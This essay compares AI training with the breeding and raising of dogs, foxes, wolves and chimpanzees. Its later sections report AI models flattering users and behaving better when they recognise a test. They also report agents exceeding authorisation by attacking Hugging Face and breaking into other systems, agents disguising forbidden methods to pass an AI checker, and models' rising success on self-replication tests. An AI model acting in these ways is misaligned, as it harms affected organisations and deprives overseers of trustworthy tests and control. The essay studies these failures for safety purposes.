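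Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne got very different results in 2008 when they tested wolves in Indiana that people had raised by hand and continued to work with as adults. The wolves followed pointing at least as well as pet dogs, while shelter dogs failed. They argued that any canine can learn the skill if it accepts people as companions early in life and then has enough chances to learn that human hands lead to food. Hare's group replied that the comparison was unfair because some of the dogs were tested under different conditions from the wolves.

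In 2021 Hannah Salomons, Hare and colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies, all between 5 and 18 weeks old. They designed the comparison to favour the wolves. People had looked after the wolf puppies almost around the clock from soon after birth, while the dog puppies had mostly stayed with their mothers and littermates. Even so, 17 of the 31 dogs that took the gesture test chose the right bowl consistently, and none of the 26 wolves did. The dogs were also far more willing to approach a stranger. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so the dogs were not simply cleverer.

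This is strong evidence that young dogs need less experience than young wolves to respond to people. It doesn't refute Udell and Wynne's result, because their wolves were adults with years of practice. Both findings fit the view that selection made the skill quicker and easier to acquire but didn't create it. In another 2021 study, Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old puppies and attributed about 43 percent of the variation in how well they followed pointing to genetic differences. The breeder's equation implies that people could improve the skill further by selecting for it.

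Wynne has also questioned the idea that dogs are naturally more compliant than wolves. *Our Canine Connection*, an editorial in a collection that included his 2021 review, reports his view that dogs forage for themselves and are less bound than wolves by a pack's complex social order. According to the editorial, he describes dogs' relationship with people as one of "super-dominance". The term alludes to the biologist Niko Tinbergen's finding that animals can respond more strongly to an exaggerated version of a natural signal, as when a bird prefers an oversized model egg to its own. On this view, a dog may respond to its owner as an unusually powerful leader, and people do have far more control over a pet's food and mating than another dog could. If Wynne is right, dogs are obedient partly because of the power people have over them, and not only because people bred them to be.

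### Animals that people raised but did not breed

Good treatment can greatly benefit an individual animal without making it safe. Hand-raised wolves accept the people who raised them and may greet them affectionately, but many remain wary of strangers and hard to control. Chimpanzees raised in human homes change more than wolves do between childhood and adulthood, which is why Cotra used one as a warning.

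In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her alongside their infant son Donald. They dressed and fed them both the same way and tested them regularly. At first Gua was better than Donald at obeying requests and eating with a spoon. But she never learned to speak, while Donald began to copy her food calls. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, when Gua was still an infant, so it shows how readily a young chimpanzee adapts to a human home but not what sort of adult Gua would have become.

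Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee born in 1973, was about two weeks old when the psychologist Herbert Terrace placed him with a family in New York to find out whether a chimpanzee could learn sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs, but as he grew stronger he bit several of his teachers, some of them badly. Terrace sent him back to a research centre in Oklahoma before he was four.

Travis, a chimpanzee, lived with Sandra Herold in Connecticut from the first days of his life. He ate at the table, dressed himself and appeared in television advertisements. In February 2009, when he weighed about 90 kilograms, he attacked Herold's friend Charla Nash, who had known him for years. Nash lost her hands, her sight and much of her face. A police officer shot and killed Travis. Tests found a sedative in his body, which may have contributed to the attack.

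These cases show that years of affectionate care do not guarantee a safe adult. They don't show how often home-raised chimpanzees attack people, because only the ones that maim somebody become famous. Still, few families could keep an adult chimpanzee at home. Dogs also kill people, but rarely. The New York Review of Books reports that 406 dogs killed more than 300 people in the United States between 1979 and 1996. Americans owned over 50 million dogs at the time, so fewer than one dog in a million killed anyone in an average year.

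Chimpanzees and dogs differ in much more than breeding, so foxes and wolves are a better comparison. Foxes bred for tameness sought out people despite having spent little time with them. Wolf pups that had spent nearly all their time with people were still much less willing than dog puppies to approach a stranger. In these animals, selection changed whole lineages more reliably than upbringing changed individuals.

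But dogs need a suitable upbringing too. In an experiment published in 1961, researchers raised puppies in a field without human contact, and those that first met people at fourteen weeks remained afraid of them. Selection seems to have worked partly by giving people more time to make friends with a young animal. Wolf pups begin to avoid strangers after about three weeks. According to Trut, ordinary farm foxes became fearful at about six weeks, while tame-line foxes did so at nine weeks or later.

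Nobody has tried to breed friendly chimpanzees. It might work, but a chimpanzee generation lasts about 25 years, so ten generations would take about 250 years, whereas foxes can breed at a year old. The failures with Gua's successors therefore show the limits of raising an animal well, but are little evidence of what selective breeding could do with chimpanzees.

In all these cases, people understood the animals much better than the animals understood them. The foxes and dogs had no reason to put on an act for their breeders. The chimpanzee Nim came closer to doing so. His teachers rewarded him for signing "dirty" when he needed the toilet, but Terrace reported that Nim learned to make the sign when he only wanted to get out of a lesson. The teachers noticed because they could easily check whether he had needed to go.

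## Whether AI training resembles breeding

Nim's teachers could change his behaviour only through what they rewarded. AI developers can also change the internal numbers that produce a system's behaviour, and they can copy the result exactly. Their work resembles breeding an animal at some stages of training and raising one at others.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which usually run into the billions and start as random values. Developers collect an enormous amount of human writing and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training software then compares this prediction with the token the writer used.

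Suppose the passage begins "The farmer milked the" and the next word is "cow". If the model gave "cow" a probability *p*, the software scores the error as −ln *p*. The error is about 1.6 when *p* is 0.2, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

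The stage of training in which a model learns from human writing is not much like breeding, because the software corrects one model instead of choosing among several. The model picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument. It can continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe, because human writing includes both.

Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and after that on ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, *r*. The predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

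1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Chess ratings use the same kind of curve. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, about 73 percent of people should prefer A. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct, so developers don't have to predict anyone's opinion.

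Training on ratings looks more like rewarding a dog with treats than like breeding one. But a trained dog's puppies have to be taught from scratch, and in the fox experiment the chosen parents passed on only about a third of their advantage in tameness, while an exact copy of a model keeps everything the original learned. The difference between breeding and upbringing, which mattered so much for wolves and chimpanzees, therefore largely disappears for copied models.

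Finally, the developers test several versions of the model and choose which one to release. This stage resembles breeding most closely, because people judge the candidates by their behaviour and keep one. However, the next model need not descend from the version they chose. Developers may start again from random weights and carry over only their data, code and methods.

| | Breeding dogs or foxes | Training a language model |
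|---|---|---|
| Speed | A fox takes about a year to reach breeding age | Retraining a small model can take 30 minutes, though a large one can take months |
| Direct adjustment | Breeders choose the parents and wait to see what the litter is like | Software adjusts the weights towards the output developers want |
| Access to internals | Breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history | Developers can read and edit every weight, but don't know what most of them do |
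| Judgement by outward behaviour | Breeders watch how the animal acts | Developers rely mostly on tests of behaviour |
| Copying | Puppies differ from their parents and from each other | Copies are identical, including any flaws |
| Ability relative to the breeder | Breeders understand far more than the animal does | Models already beat their developers at some tasks, and a superintelligence would beat them at nearly all |

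Most of these differences give developers more control than breeders had. Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that "man can act only on external and visible characters," while nature can act on every internal organ. AI developers can also act on a model's internal parts. Researchers have found a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests in some language models, and they can strengthen or weaken it directly. Such successes are still exceptions, so developers mostly have to judge a model by what it does, as a breeder judges a dog.

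In the last row of the table, the dog breeder has an advantage over the AI developer, because dogs do not understand the rules of a dog show well enough to plan around them.

### Training can change behaviour quickly

Developers have good evidence that they can reduce specific kinds of bad behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (March 2026) reported in *A3* that an AI agent had reduced language models' flattery, political bias and vulnerability to one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's rules) by training the models further.

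A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and the disclosure of private information. For each one, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed ways of training a small model, and tried them out. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip.

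The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved. If a model scored *b* on a test before training and *s* afterwards, and a perfect score was 1, the share was:

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

A model that gave honest answers 60 percent of the time before training and 90 percent afterwards had closed 75 percent (0.3/0.4) of the gap to 100 percent. The researchers used three to five tests per failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so an agent had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. An agent that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

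The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, which supported the work, they closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to simulated conversations of up to five turns, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

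The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which those researchers made proposals. The comparison was uneven, because the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But it shows how much faster this work can go than breeding, since a fox breeder who gets one litter a year would need about 150 years for as many successive attempts.

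The training resembled selection in one respect. About three-quarters of the methods used the small model's own outputs. Nearly all of those used against flattery trained the model on answers in which it had not flattered the user. The model could already behave well, and training made that behaviour more common, much as Belyaev's team made tame foxes more common by breeding from the tame ones they already had.

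The tests mattered as much as the training. When the agents trained a model against only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. Belyaev's breeders took a similar risk by judging foxes on a single test, how they reacted to a hand in the cage, but the foxes' tameness extended to other contact with people.

Chen and colleagues mostly used small models and studied failures that researchers already knew how to measure. They did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that fixing one failure can make another worse. The study is therefore good evidence that developers can shape behaviour they can measure, but it provides little evidence about behaviour nobody has thought to test for.

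### Models that learned to flatter

Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who argued in 2015 that any system that failed to do what people wanted would be "severely unfit" and would quickly disappear. Flattery is a problem for this view because, as Hendrycks warned, people can end up rewarding it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five leading AI assistants and found that all of them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. An assistant might praise a poem more warmly if the user claimed to have written it, or abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers also examined the human ratings that developers use in training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

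Even a modest preference can have a large effect. In a common form of training on ratings, developers reward high scores but penalise the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches the best balance between the two, it multiplies the odds of the model giving one answer rather than another by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is how many points higher the first answer scores and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

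Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4, and flattering answers score half a point higher than honest ones. By the formula for ratings, about 62 percent of people then prefer the flattering answer. If *β* is 0.25, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so the model ends up flattering the user in about 65 percent of its answers. A slight preference among raters can therefore make a model flatter users much more often, even if nobody wanted it to.

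OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later explained that the update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal test results looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model.

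Training GPT-4o to flatter users was an ordinary breeder's mistake, like choosing bulldogs for their flat faces. But a breeder needs many generations to remove an unwanted trait, while a developer can go back to last week's version. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that training can reduce flattery once somebody measures it. GPT-4o's flattery was unusually easy to notice, though, and users complained about it publicly. A model that was slightly too agreeable about people's investments or medical symptoms might go on for years without drawing similar complaints.

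### When a model recognises a test

Developers can correct only the problems they find in testing, so it matters whether a model behaves the same way outside tests. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes when it is being tested, may behave differently. A dog at a show may notice something unusual, but it doesn't know what the judge wants or how failing would affect its puppies.

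Some language models can work out much of this. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported with OpenAI in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually detect it by checking whether a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before it answers. This method can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, or count one that is only guessing.

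The same project tried to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. In tests of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert action fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the researchers also found that a model was less likely to act covertly when it thought it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

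How much this distorts the results depends on how often the model recognises a test. Let *m* be the true rate of bad behaviour when a model doesn't suspect a test, and *a* the share of tests it recognises. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, and testers observe a rate of:

(1 − *a*) × *m*

If the true rate is 10 percent and the model recognises 20.6 percent of the tests, testers will observe a rate of about 7.9 percent, which is a fairly useful estimate. If it recognises 95 percent, they will observe 0.5 percent and might reasonably conclude that they have nearly solved the problem. The trend in the OpenAI figure is therefore more worrying than its level, although a single training run can't establish a trend across the industry.

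None of this shows that the models have the kind of hidden motive Hendrycks fears. A model may behave better in a test simply because the test resembles the examples on which developers trained it to behave well. But testers would get misleading results with or without such a motive.

Developers have begun to treat evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a fault in itself. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased it. This is sensible, but if they measure awareness by what a model writes, they could also select for models that recognise tests and don't mention it. Researchers may do better to make tests harder to distinguish from real work.

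### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 AI agents exceeded their authorisation, in some cases harming real organisations. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

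On METR's account, the OpenAI agents behaved more like the dog in Hendrycks's story that pushed children into the Seine than like a wolf. Developers had trained them to get good results, and they pursued a good score in a way nobody wanted. This explanation doesn't make the incident much less serious for Hugging Face. The behavior also fits the outmatched ape argument better than malice would, because the loggers and farmers who harmed chimpanzees weren't malicious either.

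Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. It found no single cause, but did find that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and suspected that changes to their training were responsible. It has since added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents, including one in which the model can complete its task only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic still considers the most concerning behaviour hard to find before release.

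Breeders work in a similar way. When an animal bites somebody in a new situation, the breeder starts checking how the others behave in that situation, which works well if the first bite isn't too serious.

People can also refuse to release a model. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the kind of selection Boudry and Friederich describe, and OpenAI made it under strong commercial pressure to release. Russell predicts that an AI company will stop only if its rivals do, which looks too strong as a claim about individual models. But the decision also shows that OpenAI could not make the model reliably obedient in time, even with training methods far more precise than any dog breeder's.

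The incidents show that affectionate or polite behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to what an agent will do during a long task with access to other computers. We can't infer from them how often agents exceed their instructions, just as we can't infer from Travis's attack how often pet chimpanzees maim people.

### Who is the breeder?

AI systems now do much of the work of making their successors, but the comparison with dogs depends on humans controlling reproduction, as breeders do.

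Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is level four on a scale from zero to five, meaning that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level three or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. No area Anthropic measured had reached level five, where the AI works without human involvement.

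According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, such as messages between staff, and used its own models to rate the work. The estimate is therefore a self-assessment, and the 26 percent figure is probably less exact than it looks. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's earlier assessment of the risks of automated research, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the work.

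Other evidence also suggests that AI is doing more of the work of building AI. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Claude also prepares training data, runs experiments and carries out safety audits, and Anthropic told investors that it uses each version to help build the next. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that by November, METR had found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Outsiders can't fully check the analysis because Anthropic removed a good deal of it before publication.

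Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. New employees carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced ones work out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which goals are worth pursuing. People still have the senior job of deciding what the next model should be like and whether to release it, so AI remains domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

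But a person who makes the final decision can depend heavily on whoever prepares it. Suppose a kennel owner signs every breeding certificate, but last year's dogs have examined this year's puppies and written the reports. She formally controls reproduction, though her actual control depends on how reliable the reports are.

The scale of the work makes this hard to avoid. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further review, and other AI systems select the 50 or so that reach a person.

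To test what happens when an AI system does the shaping, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap on a simulated audit of all ten failures. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full training closed 72 percent.

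This is some of the first evidence that a less capable AI system can usefully train a more capable one, which no dog breeder has had to do. But the gap between the two was very small, with scores of 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, and the early version had already had some training in good behaviour. Sonnet 5 was also trying to do well on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge it. Success across such a small gap doesn't show whether people could usefully train a superintelligence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this problem "scalable oversight", and researchers have not solved it.

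The AI trainers did not always follow the rules either. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In some, it tried to disguise a forbidden method so that the AI system checking its plans would approve it. None of the methods the researchers finally reported came from cheating. They believe they caught most of the cheating because the agents discussed it openly in their reasoning, but they warn that agents more intent on a high score might be harder to catch.

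Honest mistakes could be just as serious as sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge, and that AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. People would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction, and chose failures with existing tests partly to avoid this problem.

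If AI systems could copy themselves without permission, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral, people would lose control of their reproduction more directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy on another machine. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate on these tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. It cautioned that the tests are simplified and that models were unlikely to manage the whole process under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step while people tried to stop them.

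Completing a chain of steps is much harder than completing any one of them. If a system had to complete six separate steps to copy itself, and had a 60 percent chance of success at each, it would complete all six less than 5 percent of the time. With a 95 percent chance at each step, it would succeed about 74 percent of the time. Steady progress on the individual steps could therefore lead to a rather sudden change in the system's ability to copy itself.

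Being able to copy themselves without permission wouldn't end AI systems' domestication, just as being able to mate without permission doesn't make dogs feral. Owners control their dogs' breeding with fences, leads and surgery. But human control of AI systems would then depend on security and on the systems' willingness to stay where they are, whereas at present it also depends on their inability to copy themselves.

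### A proposed test of care and control

The kept-dog comparison is about how an AI system would treat somebody much weaker than itself. Tests of flattery or obedience don't measure this, because they concern people who are still in charge of the system. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes observing how a capable AI system treats less capable ones. It calls this the Shepherd Test, because a shepherd looks after a flock and sometimes slaughters some of the animals.

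The aim is to see whether the system cares for the weaker agents, controls them or uses them for its own ends, and whether it can morally justify what it does. In one example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and an artificial pet that needs charging. The household robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs. It might free the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, or keep the pet away from the charger to save electricity.

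So far this is only a proposal. The three IBM researchers describe no experiment and suggest that others could build simulations based on the idea.

Passing the test as it stands would not be reassuring. The formal version scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of four measures: how far it uses weaker agents, controls them, cares for them without direct benefit, and prioritizes its own survival. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on use, control and survival, and between two limits on care. A system that was devoted to weaker agents and never exploited them would therefore fail. The formula also omits moral justification, which Bouneffouf and colleagues call crucial.

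They seem to want the test to detect when an AI system has begun to relate to others as humans relate to animals, which they consider a potentially dangerous threshold. They also seem to want it to identify systems that understand the ethics of power and would avoid "domesticating" humans. Many people who have kept animals fit the first description but not the second, and an AI system easily could too.

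The household example also makes it hard to tell care from usefulness. A robot that frees the cleaner earns a higher reward because the floor ends up cleaner. A better experiment would require the robot to sacrifice some of its reward to help, for instance by charging a robot pet that contributes nothing. Researchers could then increase the sacrifice and see when the robot stopped helping. They would also have to keep the robot from recognising the test, and find out whether kindness to a toy robot predicts how the same system would treat people who could no longer switch it off.
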